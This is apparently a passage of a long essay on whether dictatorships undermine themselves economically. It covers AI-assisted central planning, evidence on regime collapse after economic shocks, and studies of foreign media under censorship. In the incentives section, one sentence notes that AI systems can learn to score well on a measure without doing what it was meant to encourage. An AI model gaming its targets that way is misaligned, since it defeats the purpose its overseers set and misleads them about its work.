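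Knowledge that doesn't exist yet is a harder problem. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman in 1979, and it sold extremely well. Until someone tried selling one, a planner would have had no data showing that people wanted it. An AI planner could run trials, but it would have to choose which ideas to try. If a strange but good idea has a 10% chance of convincing any one backer, it has a 10% chance of getting a trial under a single planner and an 88% chance with twenty backers who judge independently. Twenty copies of the same AI model would tend to make the same judgment, so they would be little better than one.

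A more capable planner would therefore reduce the disadvantage of central planning without removing it. *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Acemoglu, 2023) similarly argues that AI could make central planning work in theory, but that even well-meant centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks. A ruler could avoid much of the problem by keeping markets and using AI to watch them, which is closer to what China does.

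### Incentives and research under AI

AI could help a ruler deal with dishonest managers. Sensors could measure what a factory can produce, so planners would no longer have to base targets on last year's results. AI managers would not want bonuses or an easy life. But AI systems can learn to do well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage, much as Soviet factories met weight targets by making goods heavier.

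The soft budget constraint would be harder to fix because its cause is partly political. Better forecasts could stop a ministry from starting the 100-million-rouble factory, but if the ministry did start it, finishing it would still bring a net gain of 20 million. A dictator also rescues firms because their workers might protest or the supporters who own them might plot. AI would not change those reasons unless the dictator no longer needed the workers or the supporters.

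Automated research could do the most to reduce the economic damage caused by fear. AI researchers can't be threatened through their families or companies, and a country whose human researchers are afraid could run millions of them. But someone must still decide what they may study and whether to act on what they find. Under Stalin, officials might have trained such a system to agree with Lysenko. The risk of distorted research would be smaller in fields where results are easy to check, such as chip design or weapons, and greater in economics, history or any other subject on which the ruler has opinions. State demand is similarly limited as a source of innovation. A government can order a better bomber or face-matching program because it knows what it wants, but it would not have ordered a new kind of consumer product like the Walkman.

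China is a dictatorship that has got far in AI without controlling everything. At the end of 2026 its best models were some months behind the leading American ones, but they were the strongest that anyone could download and run. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised Western rivals in early 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund, not a government plan. American limits on chip exports probably explain some of the remaining gap, although the United States relaxed its ban on one advanced Nvidia chip shortly before Lind's interview in January 2026. China's record is strong evidence that authoritarian rule is compatible with advanced AI research, but it is little evidence of how a state like Stalin's would do.

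### Investment when machines can replace workers

AI might help totalitarian economies most by making their usual strategy of growth through investment work. In the example of growth by investment alone, growth slowed because there were no new workers to run the new machines, so each machine added less output. Easterly and Fischer blame the Soviet decline on an extreme form of this problem. If machines could do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double output. Capital would stay at twice yearly output, and a state that invested 30% of its output could grow by 10% a year without any new ideas.

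Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), but warn that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the rest of the economy. Shortages of energy or minerals could do the same. An unforeseen shortage would be especially harmful in an economy where nobody could profit from noticing it.

Waste would also still slow growth. If a third of the state's investment went into useless factories, only 20% of output would add to useful capital, and growth would be 5% instead of 10%. A country growing at 5% is not stagnating in any ordinary sense, but it would fall behind a better-run country faster than the Soviet Union ever did. If two countries start out equally rich and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 0.5%, the first is about twice as rich after fifty years. If AI raises their growth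 to 10% and 5%, the slower country will be about eleven times as rich after fifty years as when it started, but only a tenth as rich as the faster one.

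## Whether economic failure brings regimes down

A government can stay in power for decades while its economy falls behind. Economic failure ends a regime only if people act on it. Citizens may protest because they are poorer. Soldiers and officials may stop obeying because the state can't pay them. Or leaders may decide that their country is falling behind and start reforms they can't control.

Protests and unpaid soldiers usually follow a sudden crisis, in which incomes collapse or the government runs out of money within a year or two. During slow stagnation, with growth of perhaps 1% a year, most people get no poorer and the government can still pay the police. Stagnation is more likely to affect the leaders, who can see how rival states are doing. Most of the statistical evidence is about crises, whereas the argument that totalitarian states undermine themselves is mainly about stagnation.

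### What a bad year does

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tracked transitions between dictatorship and democracy in 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. They compared years that followed growth in income per person with years that followed a fall or no change.

| Yearly chance that | After a bad year | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| a dictatorship becomes a democracy | 2.6% | 1.8% |
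| a democracy becomes a dictatorship | 5.2% | 1.6% |

In Przeworski and Limongi's data, a year of falling income tripled the risk that a democracy would collapse. It raised the risk that a dictatorship would give way to democracy by less than half, an increase small enough to be due to chance. At these rates, dictatorship would last a median of about 26 years in a country whose income fell every year and about 39 years in one whose income always grew. These figures leave out the many cases in which one autocracy replaced another, as when the Shah of Iran fell, because Przeworski and Limongi treat successive dictatorships as one.

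They also checked whether growth over several years mattered, and found that only the latest year's did. If so, the danger to a regime doesn't build up over years of slow growth. Poverty may even protect it. Dictatorships in countries with incomes below $1,000 a head, in 1985 prices, became democracies at a rate of only 0.7% a year, compared with 6.4% in countries between $5,000 and $6,000. The rate fell again in richer countries, but few dictatorships reached those incomes.

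In *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of research, Daniel Treisman finds that higher income makes democracy more likely over 10 to 20 years. He argues that the effect depends on a trigger, such as a crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader. By this argument, a stagnant dictatorship does not gain the wealth that would make democracy likely when a trigger came, but it may face more triggers. Imam and Temple (2024) studied 123 developing countries between 1971 and 2016 and found that stagnation under autocracy can turn into a collapse of output.

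### Droughts and commodity prices

Comparing how often regimes fall in bad and good economic years can mislead, because political trouble also damages economies. Investors who expect a coup may take their money abroad, causing output to fall before the coup. Several economists have therefore looked at slumps that politics could not have caused.

*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) used rainfall to estimate how changes in national income affected transitions to democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. It looked only at the part of each income change that rainfall explained. A 1% fall in income raised the yearly chance of a transition by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 3.6%. Twice as many transitions followed droughts as followed very wet years.

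A theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson could explain this. People earn less during a drought, so they lose less income by protesting. Protesters know that this opportunity is temporary and that the ruler could later withdraw a concession such as a subsidy or a tax cut, so they demand a change in who governs.

Rain had a clear effect only in the more agricultural countries, as one would expect if it worked through harvests. But drought also sends young men from villages to cities, where they may find it easier to organise. That migration would also happen mainly in farming countries, so the comparison can't rule it out as the explanation.

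Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, extended the method to 154 countries, using temperature and commodity prices as well as rain. They counted a democratic change when a country began a rise of at least three points within three years on a democracy scale from −10 to +10. Such changes began in about 4% of country-years. One percentage point less growth raised the chance of such a change beginning the following year by 1.4 percentage points.

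That estimate is fragile. It disappears when Burke and Leigh rely on commodity prices alone, and when they switch to either of two other common measures of democracy. They argue that those measures often miss the start of a transition, which is reasonable, but a strong effect should probably still have shown up in them to some extent.

Their evidence on protest is also mixed. Democratic change was more likely in years with more anti-government protests, and protests were more common when growth was low. But when they looked only at slumps caused by weather or commodity prices, they found no clear increase in protest. By contrast, *Income Growth and Revolutions*, by Carl Henrik Knutsen, finds that low short-term growth induces revolutions.

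A short slump can have lasting political effects. In *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, Ciccone and Ismailov studied the world's 32 most agricultural countries. A typical drop in rainfall from one year to the next cut farm output by about 1% and national income by about 0.4%. By two of their main measures, it raised the chance that a dictatorship would be a democracy by about 1.5 percentage points after one year and by two to three points after ten. Per 1% of national income lost, the one-year effect is about three times as large as the one Brückner and Ciccone found. Either farmers' incomes affect politics more than other people's do, or rainfall also affects politics in other ways.

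Studies of drought are weak evidence about decades of slow growth in an industrial police state, because a drought lasts a year or two and does the most damage in poor farming countries.

### Who stays loyal when the money runs out

How much economic trouble a regime can withstand depends heavily on its type. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) used records of 163 authoritarian regimes to examine growth in income per person in the year before each one fell.

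| Type of regime | Average growth in the year before it fell |
|---|---|
| Military | +0.4% |
| Personalist | −0.5% |
| Single-party | about −4% |

Geddes explains the differences by what insiders could do after leaving power. Most officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. If a recession divides them, they can return to barracks, keep their rank and often get a larger budget. Party officials have no such career to return to, so rival factions do better to share office than to fight until the party loses it. A personal ruler's followers could lose everything if he falls, so they usually stay loyal until the economy is so bad that he can't pay soldiers and public employees.

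The averages include only regimes that fell, so they can't show how many others survived equally bad years. The end of the Cold War may also partly explain the single-party figure. About a quarter of the single-party regimes in Geddes's data fell between 1990 and 1994, compared with 4% in the previous five years, and some had just lost Soviet aid. Even so, her explanation fits the earlier evidence that party regimes tend to outlast military ones.

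Rulers with other sources of money can keep insiders loyal through a crisis. In *Economic Crisis, Natural Resources, and Irregular Leader Removal in Autocracies*, Suthan Krishnarajan finds that income from natural resources protects autocrats because it pays for repression and makes it easier to borrow. In his data, which go back to 1875, economic crises seriously endangered early autocrats, but the danger lessened after the 1960s, when resource revenues became large.

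Rulers who run short of money can also manipulate elections. In *Broke autocrats, broken elections*, Adam and Tsarsitalidou studied 114 autocracies between 1980 and 2021 and found that elections became less clean when the price of a country's exports fell by more than 10% relative to its imports. They attribute this to rulers who could no longer afford to buy support. *Economic Shocks and Authoritarian Stability*, edited by Victor Shih, adds that a regime's survival depends on how long the shock lasts, how strong the ruling party is and whether the government controls the financial system. A government that controls the banks can order them to keep lending to the firms it needs.

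Crises also lead rulers to change their own regimes, but seldom towards democracy. In *How Economic Crises Make Incumbent Leaders Change Their Regimes from Within*, Djuve and Knutsen find that a crisis raises the risk of regime change led by the ruler about as much as the risk of a coup. They find no robust link between crises and democratisation led by the ruler. Many rulers use the emergency to take more power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, who allowed the 1991 election that removed him, was less typical.

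### North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria

The size of an economic failure does not decide a regime's fate. The Soviet Union's was the smallest in this table, yet it did not outlive the other governments. The figures are rough because most of these governments published poor statistics or none.

| Country | What happened to output | What happened to the regime |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Fell by about 30%, 1990–1998 | Survived |
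| Cuba | Fell by about a third, 1990–1993 | Survived |
| Venezuela | Fell by about three-quarters, 2013–2020 | Survived the slump |
| Syria | Fell by more than half in the decade after 2010 | Rebels overthrew it in 2024 |
| Soviet Union | Grew by about 2% a year in the 1980s | Collapsed in 1991 |

North Korea had depended on cheap Soviet oil to run its farms and fertiliser plants. Harvests shrank when the oil stopped coming, floods in 1995 and 1996 made the shortage worse, and many people's state rations fell to almost nothing. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that between 600,000 and one million people died, or 3% to 5% of the population. Other estimates run from about 240,000 to more than two million. Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, died in 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il took over as the famine was getting worse.

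Nobody organised a revolt. Starving people spent their days looking for food, and they had no independent unions or churches through which to act together. The state gave priority to the army, the police and the capital. Officials increasingly tolerated illegal markets, and foreign governments sent food. Senior officials had seen West Germany absorb East Germany and could expect to lose their positions if South Korea absorbed the North, so they had little to gain by defecting, however bad the economy became.

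Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies at the same time. In August 1994 crowds rioted on the Havana seafront. Fidel Castro responded by letting people leave, and more than 30,000 set off on rafts. The government also allowed farmers' markets and foreign currency, and later got cheap oil from Venezuela. A second long slump began around 2019. Protesters came out in dozens of towns in July 2021, and courts sent hundreds of them to prison. Over a million of Cuba's roughly 11 million people have since emigrated. Emigration removes many of the people most likely to protest, but also workers. The Communist Party was still in power in early 2026, when the United States moved to cut off the island's oil supplies.

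Venezuela's government survived one of the worst peacetime slumps on record. Nearly eight million people left the country. President Nicolás Maduro gave military officers control of food distribution, mining and, for a time, the state oil company, so they had more to lose from a change of government than almost anyone else. After the July 2024 election, the opposition published tally sheets showing that it had won by about two to one, but the generals backed Maduro's claim of victory.

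American forces removed Nicolás Maduro in a raid on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of his government still in place. Venezuela's regime had therefore survived the loss of its leader, at least at first, by the same definition under which Egypt's regime survived President Sadat's assassination.

Of these cases, Syria best supports the claim that regimes fall when they can't pay their soldiers. By 2024, after 13 years of civil war, inflation had reduced soldiers' pay to a few tens of dollars a month. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked Aleppo in late November and took it within days, as government troops abandoned their positions. On 4 December President Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. The rebels entered Damascus four days later, and Assad fled to Russia.

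But Syrian soldiers had been badly paid for years without giving up. More recently, Assad had lost much of his foreign help, because Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. Poverty had weakened the army, and the loss of foreign help let the rebels take advantage of that weakness. Their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025.

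### Regimes born in revolution

A regime's origins may explain some of these differences. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) examines dictatorships that emerged from violent social revolutions, including those in Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. On average, these lasted nearly three times as long as other authoritarian regimes, according to a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022). Three times the median dictatorship's lifespan of 14 years would be about 42 years.

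Levitsky and Way trace the durability of revolutionary regimes to their early conflicts. Revolutionaries seize land, attack the church or threaten neighbouring countries, and so provoke a civil war or an invasion. Some regimes don't survive it. Those that do have leaders who fear a common enemy, and an army that grew out of the party and is therefore less likely to turn against it. They have usually also destroyed the landowners, clergy and old officers who might have led an opposition. When the economy later fails, the public may be just as angry as elsewhere, but it has no allies inside the state and few organisations outside it.

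One objection is that any regime strong enough to win such a war would probably have lasted anyway. Levitsky and Way partly answer this by including in their average the revolutionary regimes that enemies soon destroyed, such as the Khmer Rouge. Regimes can also gain this kind of protection without a revolution. Soviet occupiers installed North Korea's government, which then fought a devastating war with the South. In Venezuela, the ruling party first came to power through elections and later bought the loyalty of the army it had inherited.

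The effect also seems to fade as the founders, who share memories of war, are replaced by people who are more likely to have joined the party for a career. Anderson notes in a review of the book that the Soviet regime had survived famines, purges and a world war, all far worse than anything that happened to its economy in the early 1980s. But by 1985 almost none of its leaders had fought in the revolution.

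### Why the Soviet Union collapsed

Soviet output was still rising when Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and by most Western estimates it did not fall until 1990. Few people were hungry, and the police had nearly eliminated the dissident movement. Historians disagree about why the government still collapsed within seven years.

In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after 1991, attributes the Soviet collapse mainly to a lack of money. The Soviet Union sold oil to buy grain, and the price of oil fell by more than half in 1985 and 1986. The government borrowed abroad until lenders refused. The lack of money explains the severe shortages of 1990 and 1991 better than it explains the decision to reform, which came before the price collapsed. Gorbachev's own policies made the lack of money worse. His campaign against alcohol reduced a large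 source of tax revenue, and a 1987 law let factory managers raise wages without making them compete.

Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet system was stagnant but stable and could have lasted much longer. He attributes its collapse to the ideas of Gorbachev's generation, which believed that socialism could be both humane and efficient and tried to make it so by weakening the party apparatus that held the country together. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), emphasises Gorbachev himself, arguing that nobody else in the Politburo of 1985 would have gone so far. Both accounts fit the timing, since Leonid Brezhnev had governed a slowing economy for years without attempting similar reforms.

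Nationalism explains why the Soviet Union broke up instead of just changing its government. Mark Beissinger shows in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) how protest in one republic encouraged people in others once Gorbachev had relaxed the controls. Demands for independence that looked absurd in 1987 seemed almost inevitable by 1991. But many of the grievances behind these demands were decades old, and the police had contained them for as long as the leadership wanted.

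Officials then sped up the collapse. In *Stealing the State* (1998), Steven Solnick compares their behaviour to a bank run. When local managers saw that Moscow could no longer discipline them, each had a reason to take control of state property before somebody else did. Hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, but commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed in three days.

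These accounts are mostly compatible. Stagnation gave Soviet leaders a reason to reform, but it didn't determine which reforms they chose. China and Vietnam also reformed failing planned economies, and their parties kept power by freeing markets without allowing political competition. Gorbachev allowed contested elections and open criticism before the economy had improved. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that stagnation can bring down a regime through its leaders' choices, but not that it must. It is also unusual, since Djuve and Knutsen found no general tendency for crises to make rulers democratise.

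### Staying in power while falling behind

A regime can avoid Gorbachev's fate by refusing to reform, but its rivals will go on getting richer. In the earlier example, two equally rich countries grow by 2% and 0.5% a year. If they start out the same size and the faster one spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, the slower one must spend the amounts in the table to keep up.

| Years from the start | Share of output the slower country must spend |
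|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 28% |
| 200 | 58% |

The Soviet Union was well along this path. Western estimates put its military spending in the 1980s at around 15% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States, but money alone could not close the gap in electronics. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that the country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

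Nuclear weapons let a weak country escape some of this pressure, because it can use them to deter an invasion without matching its enemy's spending. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has a few dozen warheads, although South Korea's economy is roughly sixty times as large. Deterrence fails if rivals can destroy the missiles on the ground or shoot them down, and richer countries can spend far more on learning to do both. It also doesn't relieve the pressure on a government that wants to compete with the strongest countries. Kim Jong Il could keep his regime alive without trying to catch up with them, but Soviet leaders thought they had to, even though they had thousands of warheads.

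## What comparison with freer societies does to a regime

Soviet leaders wanted to catch up because they knew how far ahead other countries were. People who know only their own country can judge it only against its past, and by that standard a slow economy may look healthy. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and income per person then grows by 2% a year in one and 4% in the other. After 35 years, income has doubled in the first country and nearly quadrupled in the second, but people in the first who know nothing about the second would see only that their own income had doubled.

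| Years from the start | Slower country's income (start = 1) | Faster country's income (start = 1) | Faster divided by slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

After 40 years, people in the slower country are more than twice as rich as they were, but they could have been nearly five times as rich. Nothing at home shows them this gap, which widens by only about 2% a year. They notice it when they watch foreign television, talk to a visiting cousin or travel.

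Knowing how much better life is in freer countries could weaken a regime by leading citizens to protest or leave, or by causing leaders to lose faith in their own system. The evidence on citizens is much better because researchers can survey thousands of them.

### West German television in East Germany

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from reaching the north-east and the area around Dresden, where about a tenth of the population lived. People called the Dresden area the "valley of the clueless". Many scholars assumed that Western television had undermined the communist government by showing East Germans how well their neighbours lived.

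*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tests the effect of West German television on East Germans, using a secret survey that an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The survey covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

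Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden, which had no reception, with seven districts that had it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who dislike a government may be keener to watch foreign channels. They then scaled up the difference between districts to allow for people whose viewing did not depend on where they lived. If support were 0.12 points higher where the signal reached, and the signal turned 60% of people into viewers, the average effect on those viewers would be 0.12 / 0.6, or 0.2 points.

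Western television raised support for the East German regime by 11% to 15%, whereas most scholars had expected it to lower support. Most of the estimates were increases of about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

The most likely reason is that people watched for entertainment. Television made viewers much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. It also seems to have made them feel slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they saw reports of crime and unemployment there, but that result could be due to chance.

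Applications to emigrate fit the survey. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Officials in the town of Weissenberg, whose residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, told their superiors that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications. The officials had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to keep the dish. But such reports persuaded the country's leaders. In 1961 party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west, but in August 1988 the leaders lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

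The study's main weakness is that it depends so much on Dresden. If people there were unhappy for some other reason, their unhappiness would look like an effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden's living conditions and its votes in 1946 were much like those elsewhere. They also got a similar result using an earlier survey of 167 people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town with little reception.

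*Media's role in the making of a democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2020) used survey data and reached the opposite conclusion, that East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the regime. In the decade after reunification, places that had received Western television also voted less for extremist parties of the left and right. The two studies are hard to reconcile, so we can't safely say whether Western television made East Germans in general more or less loyal.

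West German television did affect what East Germans wanted to buy. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, found that after reunification former viewers spent no more in total than other East Germans, but more on the kinds of goods they had seen advertised. Each extra minute of daily advertising for a kind of product in the 1980s raised spending on it by 1.5%. The difference had disappeared by 1998. Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that viewers were more inclined to think that success comes from effort rather than luck. People can want Western goods and hold Western beliefs about success without being ready to oppose their government.

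### Whether television spread the protests of 1989

Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern tested whether West German television affected protest in East Germany. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes how they mapped the television signal against 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. Counties with reception were no more likely to have protests than similar counties without it. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier study, which The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises.

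Comparisons between counties can't detect an effect that spread across the whole country. If viewers in Leipzig phoned relatives in Dresden with the news, television could have encouraged protest equally in both places. On the evening of 9 November 1989, West German television reported that the gates of the Berlin Wall were wide open, which was not yet true. According to *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019), the reports drew more and more East Berliners to the checkpoints to demand that guards let them through. The Wall then opened for viewers and non-viewers alike. Buhl (1990) concluded that Western news had, over many years, prepared East Germans for change and had sped up the revolution once it began, but had not started it.

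West German television may also have had different effects in quiet times, when it entertained people, and in a crisis, when it could expose official lies. In 1989 East German state news misreported the flight of thousands of citizens to the West. In *Sometimes less is more*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) combined 17,551 weekly approval ratings of state media with records of what West German news broadcast. People who could check the state's version against Western reports strongly disapproved of the censorship. Kern and Hainmueller's survey ended months before this crisis, so both findings could be right.

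Meeting Westerners may have had more effect than watching them on television. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with the simplest rules in districts near the border. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compared districts just inside and just outside this zone, all of which had Western television. Those inside received 13.5% more visitors. In 1989 they had 25% more days of protest, and in the free election of March 1990 the Communists' successor party won a 9.6% smaller share of the vote there than in districts outside the zone. The districts had not differed noticeably in how they voted in 1946 or in how much they protested in 1953. The effect on protest is surprisingly large for such a small difference in visitors, which is reason for some caution about the exact figure. Still, a visiting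 relative can answer questions about rent and wages, and people may trust a relative more than a broadcaster.

### Leaving and protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that unhappy customers or citizens can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He thought people usually did one instead of the other. Nearly three million people left East Germany before the Wall went up in 1961, and many of them might otherwise have led an opposition.

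In 1989 emigration from East Germany and protest within it grew together. Hungary began opening its border with Austria in May, and thousands of East Germans on holiday there escaped through it. Others occupied West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. Flight and mass demonstrations together brought the regime down. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that the relationship between the two was more complicated than his original theory suggested.

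In the earlier example, ten people would join a protest once 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 others had joined. Emigration could either prevent that protest or start it. If the first person quietly emigrates, nobody starts a protest and the other nine stay at home. But if the second person treats the departure as a sign of discontent, just like a protest, that person goes out into the street and the other eight follow. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) argues that the interaction between leaving and protesting was central to the revolution. Most of the first protesters that autumn had applied to leave. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying.

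East Germany was unusual. West Germany gave citizenship to any East German who arrived, so leaving was far more attractive than it is for most people under a dictatorship, who would have to live abroad as foreigners. Gorbachev had also made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the regime. Mass emigration has not brought down the governments of Venezuela or Cuba. Emigration is probably more dangerous to a regime when it is sudden and visible than when it goes on for years.

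### Uncensored internet in Beijing

Researchers have randomly given some citizens of a dictatorship access to the uncensored internet, which they can't do with foreign television. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes a field experiment that randomly divided about 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups. Some got free software for bypassing China's internet censorship for 18 months. For the first few months, the researchers also encouraged some of these students to visit blocked Western news sites, including with small rewards for answering questions about the news.

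Giving students free software for getting past censorship did not by itself lead them to read politically sensitive news. Many never used the software, and those who did mostly used it for other things. Students who were also encouraged to read such news kept reading it after the encouragement stopped, and the experience changed their views. They became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave the country, according to the American Economic Association (2019). The overall change was clear but limited. Across all the measured outcomes, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software of this kind.

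Students passed on little of what they learned. If 1,000 students read the foreign news and each informed person tells an average of 0.1 others, about 1,110 people end up informed. If each told 0.9 others, the total would be 10,000. Chen and Yang conclude from a model based on their data that censorship in China could survive even if many people had uncensored access, because few would look for sensitive news and those who did would tell few others.

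The experiment did not isolate the effect of comparison. Foreign news sites report things about China that Chinese media leave out, so students may have become more critical because of what they learned about their own country rather than about life abroad. The experiment also measured opinions and plans, not protest. Students at a leading university may react differently from factory workers or farmers.

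### When people think too well of foreign countries

The political scientist Haifeng Huang found in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (2015) that Chinese people who overestimated living conditions abroad had lower opinions of China and its government. When he corrected their mistakes, their opinions of China improved. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2015), many Chinese people romanticised the West because they had little reliable information about it. A later experiment with 1,200 people suggests that even favourable foreign news can improve people's view of China when they choose to read it (PoliSciData's *Foreign Media Positively Affects Chinese Citizens' Views on Home Country*).

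Whether accurate information hurts a regime therefore depends on what people believed before. If incomes abroad are three times as high, the truth will reassure someone who thought they were five times as high and shock someone who thought they were about equal. This might also help explain the applications to leave Dresden, since people who never saw West Germany on television could easily imagine it as better than it was.

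Chinese misconceptions have since changed direction. *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”* (Huang 2021) describes how admiration for foreign prosperity once fed dissatisfaction at home. In more recent research, Huang found that the Chinese public greatly overestimates how well other countries think of China. Telling people the real poll results moderately changed how they rated China and its system of government. This research concerned China's reputation rather than its living standards, but it suggests that accurate information about the rest of the world may no longer help the government as it did in 2015.

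### What leaders saw abroad

The dilemma Bryan Caplan described, in which leaders either fall behind or learn too much, depends more on leaders than on citizens. The best-known example is Boris Yeltsin's visit to a supermarket near Houston in September 1989. He wrote in his memoir *Against the Grain* (1990) that the full shelves had made him feel sick with despair for the Soviet people.

Yeltsin already opposed the Soviet leadership before he visited Houston. He had attacked the pace of reform in 1987, lost his job as head of the party in Moscow, and won a landslide there against the party's candidate in March 1989. The visit may have persuaded him that socialism could not be repaired, since he left the Communist Party in 1990, but by then many people who had made no such visit were also losing faith.

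Mikhail Gorbachev visited Western Europe several times in the 1970s, before he led the Soviet Union, and later recalled wondering why Soviet people lived worse. In 1983 he toured Canadian farms with the Soviet ambassador, Alexander Yakovlev, who had studied at Columbia University and later became one of the main designers of Gorbachev's reforms.

Other well-travelled leaders drew different lessons. Andrei Gromyko lived in the United States as a diplomat and then served as Soviet foreign minister for 28 years without becoming a reformer. Deng Xiaoping rode a bullet train in Japan in 1978 and went home to promote markets but not elections. Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London and Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, yet both became dictators.

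Stories like Yeltsin's are weak evidence that travel changes officials' minds, because reformers have more reason to remember such trips than officials who were unmoved by them. If a tenth of all officials became reformers whether or not they had travelled, a country that sent 10,000 officials abroad would still produce 1,000 reformers with memories of foreign shops. To measure the effect of travel, one would need to compare officials who travelled with similar officials who stayed at home. That is hard to do because governments choose whom to send, and may pick people who are already curious about the West or people whose loyalty seems beyond doubt.

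Statistical studies of education abroad are somewhat more useful. In *Who Democratizes?* (2017), Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders who had studied in the West were more likely to oversee a move to democracy. Stegmann cites Antonio Spilimbergo's finding that people educated abroad promote democracy at home only if they studied in democratic countries. But countries that send their future leaders to Western universities may already have been more open to democracy, and several years at a university involve much more than seeing a richer country. The idea that comparison makes leaders lose faith is plausible and fits the Soviet case, but nobody has shown how often it happens.

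### North Korea's ban on foreign media

North Korea goes further than any other country to prevent its people from comparing their lives with those in freer societies. By South Korean estimates, income per person is about thirty times as high in the South. Films and dramas smuggled in on memory cards show some of this difference, even when they are fiction. A December 2020 law set penalties of up to 15 years of hard labour for watching South Korean programmes and death for distributing them on a large scale. A 2023 law punishes speaking in a South Korean style.

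North Korea enforces its new laws against foreign media. South Korea's unification ministry reported in 2024 that the North had publicly executed a 22-year-old man in 2022 for listening to 70 South Korean songs, watching three films and sharing them. The UN human rights office interviewed more than 300 people who had left the country, and reported in September 2025 that the government had executed people under the new laws for distributing foreign programmes and that surveillance had become more pervasive over the previous decade. Nobody outside the government knows how many people it has executed for this, because so few people now escape. Just over 1,000 North Koreans reached the South in 2019, and only 236 did in 2024.

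Before the pandemic, North Korea's ban on foreign videos was far from effective. In a large survey by South Korea's unification ministry, more than 80% of those who had left the North between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos there. People who escape are probably more interested in the outside world than those who stay, so the share in the whole population was presumably lower. Escapees also describe paying bribes to avoid punishment.

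The penalties show that North Korea's leaders fear comparison, but that fear could be mistaken, as East Germany's may have been when its leaders sent youths to tear down aerials. South Korean dramas have circulated in the North for more than twenty years without a known mass revolt, though they may have made people more cynical about the government or more willing to escape. North Koreans who grew up hearing that the South was poor have more to learn from accurate information than Chinese people who already overestimated the West. The East German and Chinese evidence that foreign media can be harmless to a regime is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if North Korea lifted its ban.

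### Filtering and chatbots

The software that screens Chinese posts could also make it cheaper to control what people learn about other countries. The software can examine photographs and video as well as text, so a government could allow foreign cookery programmes but remove a clip that compares hospital waiting times. According to Law, leaked documents also show China exporting filtering systems that use AI to mark some users and internet traffic as suspicious. Governments with much less expertise than China could buy the same controls.

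Chatbots may matter more than filters, because people ask them about the world directly. In Truex's interview, Molly Roberts compares today's few leading chatbots to the handful of television channels that once supplied most people's news. China can block ChatGPT, and most people there will then use a domestic model such as DeepSeek. Jennifer Pan says Chinese models clearly began refusing questions about censored subjects after the government required them to.

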